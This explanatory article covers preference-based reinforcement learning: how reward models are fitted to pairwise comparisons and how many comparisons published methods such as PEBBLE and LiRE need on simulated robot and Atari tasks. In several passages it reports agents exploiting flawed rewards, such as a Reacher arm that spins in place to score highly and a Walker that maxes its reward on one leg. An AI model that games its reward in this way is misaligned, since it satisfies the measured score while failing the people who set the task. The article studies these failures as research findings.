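# How Much Preference Data Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Needs, and Stalling When Data Are Scarce

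## How comparisons become behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good formula, but people can still recognise good behaviour, so preference-based methods use their judgements instead.

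The DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, includes a two-legged figure called the Walker and a hand-written reward for walking. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained an agent on that reward, and it got maximum scores using only one leg. They then trained an agent on 200 of their own judgements between pairs of one-second clips, and it walked on both legs. A person can pick the better clip in a moment, but writing "walk naturally" as a function of joint angles and velocities is much harder, and a formula that comes close may still reward hopping.

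A comparison is one judgement between two pieces of behaviour (papers also call it a query, a label or a piece of feedback). Each comparison takes some of the judge's time. A training run's label budget is the total number of comparisons it may use.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later systems follow:

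1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, and the software records what happens.
2. The software cuts short stretches of states and actions, called segments, out of the recordings and shows them to a judge in pairs.
3. The judge picks the better segment of each pair, and the answer goes into a growing dataset.
4. A supervised learning step fits a reward model, a function that scores each state and action, to all the answers so far.
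5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the loop starts again.

The reward model makes learning from comparisons practical because it can score every step of an agent's practice. An agent may need millions of steps, too many for a person to score.

Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds, which on their robot tasks came to between 15 and 60 time steps. Their contractors could also call a tie, which the software stored as half a vote for each segment, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the instructions were to prioritise movement to the right and to treat moving left as worse than not moving at all. This preference for standing still over moving left is relevant to stalling, in which a policy stays nearly stationary although the task requires movement.

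### From a choice to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the reward model's scores over each segment and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first segment is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The reward model's parameters then change so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

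loss = −[ y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P) ]

Here y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0 if the judge chose the first segment, the values are swapped if the judge chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the summed rewards are 3 and 2. Then P = e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.731. If the judge preferred the first segment, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and the parameters are adjusted more.

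Only the difference between the sums matters. Sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.731, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output before training on it. In the example, the loss pushes up the score of every step in the preferred segment equally and pushes down the score of every step in the rejected one, whether or not the step affected the judge's choice. One comparison between two 50-step segments therefore cannot show which steps mattered. Learning this takes many comparisons in which good and bad steps appear in different combinations, which is a large part of why the number of comparisons matters.

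*PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over from offline to online training, still fits its reward model with the same probability and loss. This formula assumes that people judge segments by summed reward, which may not be the best assumption. In a task that gives a reward only at a goal, two segments that both miss the goal have equal sums even if one heads towards it and the other away, yet most judges would not call that a tie. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared summed reward with regret, roughly how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones, and found that regret described human choices better. Its proofs are more worrying for anyone deciding how many comparisons to collect, because if people judge by summed reward, even an unlimited supply is not guaranteed to identify the best policies. An unlimited supply does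 identify them under a regret model if people judge by regret.

Most experiments avoid the question by replacing human judges with a scripted teacher, a program that compares segments using the task's true reward. This is the benchmark's own reward function, which is hidden from the agent and which researchers use to evaluate it. A perfect teacher always picks the segment with the higher total reward, so a segment that totals 3 always beats one that totals 2, and so does one that totals 2.001. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, added teachers with human-like flaws. One draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and would pick the 3 over the 2 about 73% of the time. Others flip one answer in ten, give extra weight to the end of the clip, declare ties between similar segments, or skip pairs in which neither segment shows much of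 the wanted behaviour. Scripted teachers are fast and free and make a whole run repeatable, but a published count of the comparisons needed may come from a judge unlike any person.

### Online, offline, and without a reward model

The loop above is online training, in which the judge compares the agent's own behaviour while the agent learns. Offline training starts from a fixed set of recordings. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting, where the agent has a pool of recorded behaviour without rewards and a smaller set of comparisons between segments from that pool, and is not allowed to act in the environment. The usual method is to fit a reward model to the comparisons, use it to score every step in the pool, and then train the agent on the scored pool with a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for recorded data.

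When deciding how many comparisons to collect, the important difference between online and offline training is coverage, or how well the compared segments represent the behaviours a policy might choose. Online training can fill gaps in coverage as it goes, while offline training cannot add behaviour missing from its recordings. If an online policy finds an odd way to score well, the judge sees clips of it and can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this correction by collecting all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The policy still practised in the game, so the test was not fully offline, but the comparisons were fixed. Early in online training, an untrained policy acts erratically and visits few states, which gives the judge little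 worth comparing.

A separate choice is whether to have a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit the policy straight to the comparisons. They start from the regret view of human judgement, in which a segment's score is the sum of its actions' advantages, where an advantage measures how good an action is next to what the best policy would do. In the version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals a constant times the logarithm of the probability with which that policy takes it. So the sums in the Bradley-Terry formula can become

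R = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, α is the constant, and γ discounts later steps. Minimising the usual loss now makes the actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in rejected ones, and the reinforcement learning step disappears. Yang and colleagues drop the reward model by another route. They train a policy in advance that takes a vector of a few hundred numbers as an instruction, and then use the comparisons to search for the right vector and to fine-tune the pretrained network.

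Scarce data are still a problem when a policy is fitted directly. Hejna and colleagues point out that with a finite set of comparisons, many policies reach the same lowest loss, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings. To counter this, they give rejected segments less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to recorded actions. They also start from behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions without any reward. Behaviour cloning uses no comparisons, so it is also a useful baseline. If a preference-based method does no better than cloning the same recordings, its labels have not measurably improved the policy.

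### What a budget counts

Papers tend to report a single number, but training from preferences uses several resources, including comparisons, rater time and frames of video. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, so 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. Pairs that raters mark "can't tell" take just as long and add no data. Longer clips were more informative for the reward model per comparison but less informative per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what they were looking at.

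Environment steps are usually far more plentiful than labels. An Atari run in the same work used 50 million steps of play but only 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step segments, so a judge saw at most 275,000 steps. The costs were still close, at about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage, in 2017 prices. Simulated steps cost little, but steps on a physical robot take hours and wear out parts, so a method that saves comparisons by using more environment steps may not be worthwhile there.

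The number of comparisons can also vary independently of the number of segments, since N segments contain N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Hejna and colleagues built one kind of dataset from 20,000 segments with 10,000 comparisons, using each segment once, and another from 2,500 segments with every pair compared, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The second has an eighth of the recorded behaviour and some 300 times as many labels. Which dataset counts as larger depends on whether labels or recordings are harder to get. One of their baselines, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, also needed 3.84 million additional steps in the simulator, and they acknowledge that the contest was not fair.

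When comparisons come from rankings, their count means little without the number of separate answers that produced them. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rank three, four or five images of a robot's progress at once, yielding three, six or ten pairwise comparisons respectively. A reward model can learn from the pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, or from the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best item left and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two items. Ten comparisons from one ranking provide less information than ten separate judgements because some follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C), and a single misjudged image can make several pairs wrong together.

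### Three meanings of "enough"

By one standard, a budget of comparisons is enough if the reward model trained on them can predict choices that were not in its training data. This is easy to check by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often the model gives the higher reward to the segment the judge chose.

Preference data can be enough in the sense that the resulting policy does as well as one trained on the true reward. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues measure this by normalised return, which is the preference-trained policy's average true reward divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means the two averages are equal.

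Or it can be enough in the sense that the agent does what people wanted, which was the point of the exercise.

The first can be a poor guide to the second. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, a very large number by the field's standards.

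| Task | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring a spoon to a mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. Reinforcement learning had worked as intended, since the learned reward scored the spinning at 45.0 and the competent policy at 3.4. The problem was that the comparisons covered too little behaviour. Held-out comparisons come from the same pool of behaviour as the training comparisons, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be well outside that pool. In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model could predict choices almost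 perfectly from the signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon continues behind the patient's head. More comparisons from the same recordings would probably have done little to correct this, but a few showing the spoon in the wrong place might have helped.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that, for language models, more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality.

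The second and third meanings differ when the true reward describes the task poorly. A Walker that uses only one leg can earn the maximum score, and so succeed completely by normalised return, yet anyone watching would call it a failure. Christiano and colleagues asked people to favour clips in which the Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright. The policy trained on those answers clearly beat the one trained on a scripted teacher's answers, even when scored by the true reward, so parity with the true reward is not a ceiling. Some behaviours have no true reward, so the second test cannot be applied. When the same researchers taught the Hopper to do backflips, they could only describe the goal in words and judge from videos whether the robot had met it.

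## Comparisons used in online training, task by task

Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach the Hopper to backflip, which took less than an hour of the trainers' time. They used another 800 to teach the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the Atari driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars. Each number of comparisons worked once, in the opinion of the people who gave the labels, but these results don't show whether 300 would have been enough.

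On tasks with a true reward, researchers can test whether a smaller budget would be enough. In tests on simulated walkers, simulated robot arms and video games, the budgets that let an agent match one trained on the true reward ranged from about 700 to as many as 50,000 comparisons.

### The 2017 budgets

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making the four-legged Ant run. The agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a scripted teacher, from 700 comparisons by people, or from the true reward. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the true-reward agents on all eight tasks, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for any behaviour that usually came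 before high reward.

Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one, except on the Ant, where human labels did better. This ratio deserves little weight because the human results come from one run per task, compared with five for each scripted budget. In addition, on two of the tasks the rater was one of the researchers, and on the Hopper a contractor did not follow the labelling schedule and the agent's progress was irregular.

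The method collected a quarter of the comparisons, 175 out of 700, from an untrained policy. It then requested them less and less often, reaching half the original rate after 2 million time steps. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model early and left some labels for behaviour it had not yet discovered.

Atari games needed more comparisons than the robot tasks. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and the scripted teacher gave up to 5,500. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 scripted comparisons matched the true-reward agent or came close. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on scripted comparisons got near it but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up, though they clearly learned to play. One sentence of the paper lists the scripted Atari budgets as 350, 700 and 1,400, but this looks like a mistake carried over from the robot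 tasks, since the results that follow mention 3,300.

On most of the games, 5,500 human comparisons did as well as 5,500 scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. The researchers suggested that the shortfall might come from labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, or bursts of labelling that concentrated comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so by the end of a 5,500-comparison run it had dropped the first 2,500.

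### How PEBBLE cut the count

The reinforcement learning algorithms in the 2017 system learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard that data. They work well with a reward model that keeps changing, but they need a lot of interaction with the environment. PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, replaces them with an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds a period of exploration before the first comparison.

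For its first 10,000 steps, a PEBBLE agent has no judge. It earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here, s is the current state and sₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has already visited. If the agent has often been in similar states, the distance is small and so is the reward. An agent that maximises this reward tries many different movements, so the judge's first comparisons are between clips that differ meaningfully.

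The agent then learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from behaviour produced by earlier versions of the policy. SAC stores every step and its reward in a buffer and reuses them many times. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step, because the old rewards may be wrong. For example, the reward model might give lunging forward a high score after 140 comparisons, and the next 140 might show that the judge dislikes lunges. Without the recalculation, the agent would keep learning to lunge from the old scores in the buffer.

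Lee and colleagues tested both ideas with 1,400 comparisons on Quadruped-walk, in which a four-legged robot has to walk. Relabelling the old experience improved the result substantially, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. They also added exploration to Preference PPO, their re-implementation of the 2017 method, and it helped on Quadruped and Walker.

PEBBLE trained on 400, 700 or 1,400 scripted comparisons on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk. With 1,400, it performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, with up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, the comparisons came in ten sessions 20,000 steps apart, so they ran out after roughly 200,000 steps and the reward model stayed fixed from then on.

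Robot-arm tasks took far more comparisons. In Meta-world, a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, the researchers used 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. They used 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC on all six tasks. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours, which helps explain why a program answered them.

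The budgets were much smaller when people did the judging. The researchers themselves taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, a cart to swing a pole with 50, and a Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip does not establish an eighteenfold reduction in the number needed, because in each case the trainers judged their own robot's flips, there was no common score, and no one has published an attempt with fewer comparisons.

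PEBBLE became the usual starting point for later online methods, and Yang and colleagues list several of them. *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from foundation models, used PEBBLE as the base for every method it compared and allowed up to 20,000 feedback samples. *PB²* (2025) used only 4 to 20 comparisons on simple two-dimensional navigation and maze tasks.

### Changing only the number

These budgets were used with different algorithms, tasks and teachers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect by training the same online method on the same Meta-world tasks with different numbers of comparisons.

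Like contrastive preference learning, the method has no reward model and assumes that people judge segments by regret, but it also records which policy produced each segment. Without that record, it could attribute the effects of a poor policy to chance in the environment. In online training, the policy behind each segment is already known because the agent's own policies produced them all. Each comparison pairs a segment from the newest policy with one from a policy picked at random from the last 25, and the comparisons continue throughout training. The method used no exploration phase and took its budgets from the PEBBLE experiments. It reached success rates comparable to PEBBLE's with 8.8% as many parameters.

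Cho and colleagues found that performance improved overall as the number of comparisons increased. Because the algorithm and tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that more comparisons help. They also found that online training was quite sensitive to how the software chose its comparisons, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a different selection rule.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives scores at up to five comparison budgets per task. It re-ran PEBBLE as a baseline for a new method, with B-Pref's code, a perfect scripted teacher and ten runs per condition. The number of comparisons per session changed with the budget so that labelling always stopped at the same point in training. The batch size for fitting the reward model also changed with the budget, so the number of comparisons was not quite the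 only thing that varied.

These scores are normalised returns averaged over the whole of training. An agent that earns 20% of the true-reward agent's score for the first half of a run and 100% for the second half gets 0.6, even though it ends up performing equally well. The score depends on how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it finishes, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the final policy was 26% worse.

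On Walker, the score rose from 0.21 with 50 comparisons to 0.59 with 250, 0.74 with 500 and 0.85 with 1,000. The first 200 extra comparisons raised the score more than the next 750 did. On Sweep Into, the task of sweeping an object into a hole, each doubling of the comparisons raised the score more than the one before. The score was 0.15 with 2,500 comparisons, 0.17 with 5,000, 0.28 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. Someone who stopped at 5,000 might have concluded that labels did not help on this task. On Quadruped, the score barely rose between 250 and 500 comparisons but rose a lot between 500 and 1,000. Scores in individual runs typically varied by about 0.2 around these averages, so small differences between neighbouring budgets mean little.

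All of those labels were correct, but the same experiments also used B-Pref's teacher that flips one answer in ten. On Quadruped, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons from this teacher gave scores of 0.36, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55. The second thousand barely raised the score, and all 2,000 gave about the same result as 500 from a perfect teacher. On Walker, 1,000 comparisons with errors did about as well as 500 without. The errors therefore multiplied the number of comparisons needed by about four on Quadruped and two on Walker, and estimates made with a perfect teacher will probably be too low for people. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels by training the reward model towards 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, but this made little difference.

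They also varied which pairs the teacher saw while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. On Quadruped, with 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced better policies than choosing pairs at random. The uncertain pairs included more ties, so a tie between well-chosen segments can be more useful than a clear preference between uninformative ones. Choosing pairs to be as different as possible worked no better than choosing at random. Moving more of the labelling to the start or end of training did not help much on most tasks.

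Selecting comparisons by uncertainty does not reliably reduce the number needed. In the PEBBLE experiments it gave no extra benefit on Walker or Cheetah, and Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

### The budgets side by side

The table uses words to describe results that were reported as learning curves. Decimals are PEBBLE's scores averaged over training, taken from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* and listed in the same order as the budgets beside them. "True reward" means each team's own reference algorithm. These algorithms differ in strength, so two entries marked "matched" may describe quite different levels of skill.

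| Task | Method | Year | Label source | Comparisons | Result relative to training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Scripted | 700 | Nearly matched |
| Eight robot tasks | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Scripted | 1,400 | Slightly better |
| Eight robot tasks | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Human | 700 | Usually slightly below the scripted-label result |
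| BeamRider, Pong | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Scripted | 3,300 | Matched or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Scripted | Up to 5,500 | Close, after slower learning |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Scripted | Up to 5,500 | Never matched |
| Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Human | 5,500 | Better |
| Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | PEBBLE | 2021 | Scripted | 1,400 | Matched |
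| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | PEBBLE | 2021 | Scripted | Up to 10,000 | Matched |
| Drawer Open, Sweep Into | PEBBLE | 2021 | Scripted | Up to 50,000 | Matched |
| Walker | PEBBLE, re-run | 2024 | Scripted | 50; 250; 500; 1,000 | 0.21; 0.59; 0.74; 0.85 |
| Cheetah | PEBBLE, re-run | 2024 | Scripted | 50; 500 | 0.35; 0.86 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE, re-run | 2024 | Scripted | 50; 250; 500; 1,000; 2,000 | 0.38; 0.53; 0.56; 0.86; 0.94 |
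| Button Press | PEBBLE, re-run | 2024 | Scripted | 2,500; 5,000; 10,000; 20,000 | 0.37; 0.48; 0.66; 0.72 |
| Sweep Into | PEBBLE, re-run | 2024 | Scripted | 2,500; 5,000; 10,000; 20,000 | 0.15; 0.17; 0.28; 0.53 |
| Five Meta-world tasks | Policy-labeled Preference Learning | 2025 | Scripted, judging by regret | PEBBLE's 2021 budgets | Comparable to PEBBLE |

Researchers chose most of these budgets in advance. Only the rows with several budgets give evidence of how few comparisons would be enough, and even those don't include results for budgets between the values tested.

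### Why tasks differ so much

In the re-run, the score on Sweep Into with 20,000 comparisons was lower than the score on Walker with 250. The algorithm and the teacher were the same, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the settings used for each.

The number of joints does not explain why manipulation needs more comparisons than walking. The Meta-world arm has four controls (three directions of movement and a gripper), the Walker has six and the Quadruped has twelve, yet the arm needs the most comparisons by a wide margin. Among the walking robots, the Quadruped did worse than the Walker with 500 comparisons, better with 50, and about the same with 1,000. More joints may still make a task harder, but a fair test would add joints to one robot and keep the task the same, which none of these experiments did.

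A more plausible explanation is that walking is repetitive. A control-suite episode lasts about 1,000 steps and a segment lasts 50, so once a robot is walking, each of the 20 segments in an episode looks much like the others, and what the reward model learns from one comparison applies to the whole episode. To sweep an object into a hole, by contrast, the arm has to reach the object, make contact and push it in the right direction. An attempt takes a few hundred steps, and a segment of 10 to 32 steps may show only one of these stages. The reward model then needs comparisons within each stage, and also between stages so that it does not assign a higher reward to hovering neatly beside the object than to pushing it clumsily.

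This is conjecture. The closest test is by Lee and colleagues, who varied segment length in PEBBLE and found that the agent learned more from longer segments than from single steps. They used Quadruped, which has no stages to miss. Repeating the experiment on Sweep Into with a fixed budget would be a better test.

Meta-world tasks also vary between attempts. In the PEBBLE experiments, the arm and the goal started in random positions, so the reward model had to learn how the object's position relates to the goal's, whereas for a walker, moving forward is always good. Nobody compared fixed with random positions, so this explanation is untested too.

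Rare success can also increase the number of comparisons needed, because a teacher that judges only by points rates two clips equal whenever neither contains a success. This is unlikely to explain the arm results, because the Meta-world rewards in these experiments give partial credit throughout the task. Enduro provides better evidence. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, and the agent trained on scripted labels learned slowly. Human raters favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. This supports the idea that raters can make up for rare success by rewarding partial progress, but it comes from one human-labelled run, and no experiment varied how often success occurred.

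There is some direct evidence that the reward model's inputs also matter. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, PEBBLE learned Cheetah-run and Sweep Into to some degree from joint and object positions, but when given camera images, it could not learn a reward that produced a reasonable policy for either task. Arm states are hard to tell apart even without images. Observations in the Meta-world buffer had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two observations point in the same direction.

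The same paper also tested a reward network that processed the state and the action separately before combining them. With 2,500 comparisons, this change alone raised the score from 0.15 to 0.33 on Sweep Into and from 0.37 to 0.58 on Button Press. With 20,000 comparisons, the two networks were about equal on both tasks. On Walker, the new network was slightly worse at every number of comparisons tested. The paper concludes that changing the network has no meaningful effect, which is fair for the walking tasks and for large numbers of comparisons. On the arm tasks, though, the new network did about as well with 2,500 comparisons as the old one did with 5,000 to 10,000, so part of the apparent difficulty of manipulation may come from the reward network.

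## How results change as a fixed preference dataset shrinks

In online training, a larger label budget changes the recordings as well as the labels, because an agent with a better reward model behaves differently. In offline training, researchers can train the policy on the same recordings and vary only the number of comparisons.

Published experiments differ in how far they keep the recorded behaviour fixed while varying the number of comparisons. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept a large pool of recorded behaviour and varied the number of comparisons from 50 to 2,000. Hejna and colleagues (2023) kept 5,000 segments and varied how often each one appeared in a comparison. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, tested 50 and 500 comparisons, but their policies seem to have learned only from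 the segments in those comparisons, so the recordings shrank too. Behaviour cloning ignores the labels, but its average success rate in their experiments rose from 46.2% with 50 comparisons to 57.3% with 500. Those 11 points must come from the extra recordings. A preference-based method that gained only 11 points over the same range may therefore have learned nothing from the extra labels.

### Fewer labels, same recordings

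Choi and colleagues trained agents with SAC on the true reward in eight Meta-World tasks, recording everything the agents did until the success rate was near 50%. A scripted teacher compared 25-step segments by total true reward and declared a tie if the totals differed by less than 12.5 out of a possible 250. The researchers then followed the usual offline method and trained the policy with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem to lead to more reward.

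They made new recordings because offline algorithms can do well on D4RL, the usual collection, even with wrong rewards. On the new recordings, IQL succeeded about 10% of the time with a reward of zero everywhere and 86% of the time with the true reward. With zero reward, IQL has no basis for weighting one action above another, so it does roughly what behaviour cloning does. The 10% is therefore a fair estimate of the success rate achievable from these recordings without any comparisons.

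The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks, with six runs per task.

| Method | What the comparisons train | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) | A policy, without a reward model | 15% | 16% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | Action values | 24% | 30% |
| Ordinary reward model | A reward for each step | 40% | 44% |
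| Preference Transformer | A reward model that reads the segment as a sequence | 41% | 39% |
| OPRL | Several reward models, whose disagreements pick the next comparisons | 43% | 43% |
| SeqRank | A reward model, from short chains of comparisons | 50% | 54% |
| Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE) | A reward model, from long ranked lists | 75% | 83% |

For five of the seven methods, doubling the comparisons added less than four points to the average success rate. Results also differed widely between tasks. On Drawer Open, the ordinary reward model already gave a 98% success rate with 500 comparisons. On three other tasks it did no better than a reward of zero, with success rates of 10% against 12% for pressing a button from above, 0% against 2% for pressing the button behind a wall, and 25% for both on Sweep Into. Using 1,000 comparisons barely changed these three results. When Choi and colleagues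 varied the number from 50 to 2,000 on Sweep Into, Box Close and the button behind a wall, the ordinary reward model stayed below 50% on all three.

With 200 comparisons, LiRE averaged 66% over the eight tasks, while the ordinary reward model averaged 44% with 1,000. Both used the same recordings and the same kind of answers, which suggests that these tasks don't need many more than 2,000 comparisons.

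Inverse Preference Learning, which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023, gained six points from the second 500 comparisons. It learns an action value Q(s, a), the long-run reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and works backwards to the reward of a single step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. These implied rewards go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the comparisons train the action values directly. There is no separate reward model to tune, but the comparisons must shape long-run values, and errors in those values directly affect the policy. This could make the method more sensitive to a shortage of comparisons, although none of these experiments isolates the effect.

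### Ranked lists and a linear score

LiRE changes which pairs the judge sees and how the reward model turns scores into probabilities.

Researchers usually draw each pair independently, so 500 comparisons cover 1,000 segments, each appearing once. LiRE instead sorts segments into a ranked list, placing each new one by binary search. If the list has seven groups, ordered from worst to best, the judge first compares the new segment with a member of the fourth group. If the new segment is better, the judge compares it with a member of the sixth, and if it is worse than that one, with a member of the fifth. A tie at any point puts the segment in that group and ends the search. The judge needs at most three comparisons to place the segment relative to everything in the list.

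Building a list of M segments takes on the order of M log M answers and yields M(M − 1)/2 training pairs. Because longer lists need more answers per segment, Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 answers. In their experiments, 500 answers covered only about 240 segments but produced about 5,700 training pairs.

These pairs give the reward model some information about the strength of a preference, although, as with any ranking, they are not independent. If A ranks below B and B below C, the model trains on all three pairs, and the easiest way to fit them is to score C further above A than above B. When each segment appears in only one pair, the labels don't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

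The second change replaces the exponential Bradley-Terry formula with a linear one:

P = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

The reward for each step is 1 + tanh(f), where f is the network's output, so the sums stay positive. Segments with summed rewards of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.6 that the first is preferred, compared with 0.731 under the exponential formula. Adding 100 to both sums would bring the probability close to 0.5, but doubling both would leave it at 0.6.

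The linear formula stretches the top of the reward scale. Suppose an exponential model fits the answers best when three segments total 1, 2 and 3. To predict the same probabilities, a linear model needs totals proportional to e¹, e² and e³, or about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two gaps between neighbouring segments were equal in the exponential model, but in the linear model the upper gap is almost three times the lower one. Choi and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy tell the best behaviour from the merely good.

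With 500 comparisons, the linear formula alone raised average success across the eight tasks from 40% to 54%, and ranked lists alone raised it to 46%. Using both raised it to 75%. The linear formula needs no extra labels, and it helped the ordinary reward model more than another 500 comparisons did.

They also varied the length of the lists while keeping the total at 500 answers. On Lever Pull, success rose from 70% with separate pairs to 96% with five lists of 100 answers and 99% with a single list of 500. The single list covers the fewest segments, so a lack of variety probably did not limit the reward model on this task.

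One of the researchers also answered 200 comparisons for each method on a separate set of button-press recordings. With the linear formula, LiRE reached 91%, SeqRank 74% and separate pairs 43%. These results support the scripted ones, but they come from one task and one judge, who helped to design the method. LiRE's questions are also hard to divide among many judges because each one depends on the previous answer, and its sorting assumes that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

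### How long the reward model trains

LiRE's extra pairs also give the reward model more training updates. Choi and colleagues trained both LiRE's reward model and the ordinary one for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 512 pairs. Five hundred separate pairs fit into one batch, which would give the ordinary reward model about 300 updates. The 5,700 pairs from LiRE's lists need 11 or 12 batches, which would give its reward model more than 3,000. LiRE's advantage could therefore come partly from the additional updates.

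An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to check this by repeating the test with 5,000 epochs and the same 500 comparisons. The results are again averages over the eight tasks.

| Reward model | 300 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, exponential formula | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked lists, exponential formula | 46% | 75% |
| Ranked lists, linear formula | 75% | 81% |

Longer training raised the ordinary reward model's result by 16 points, compared with three points from doubling the number of comparisons. On the three tasks where it had done no better than a reward of zero, success rose to between 25% and 36%. The 500 answers already contained useful information that the reward model had not trained long enough to learn.

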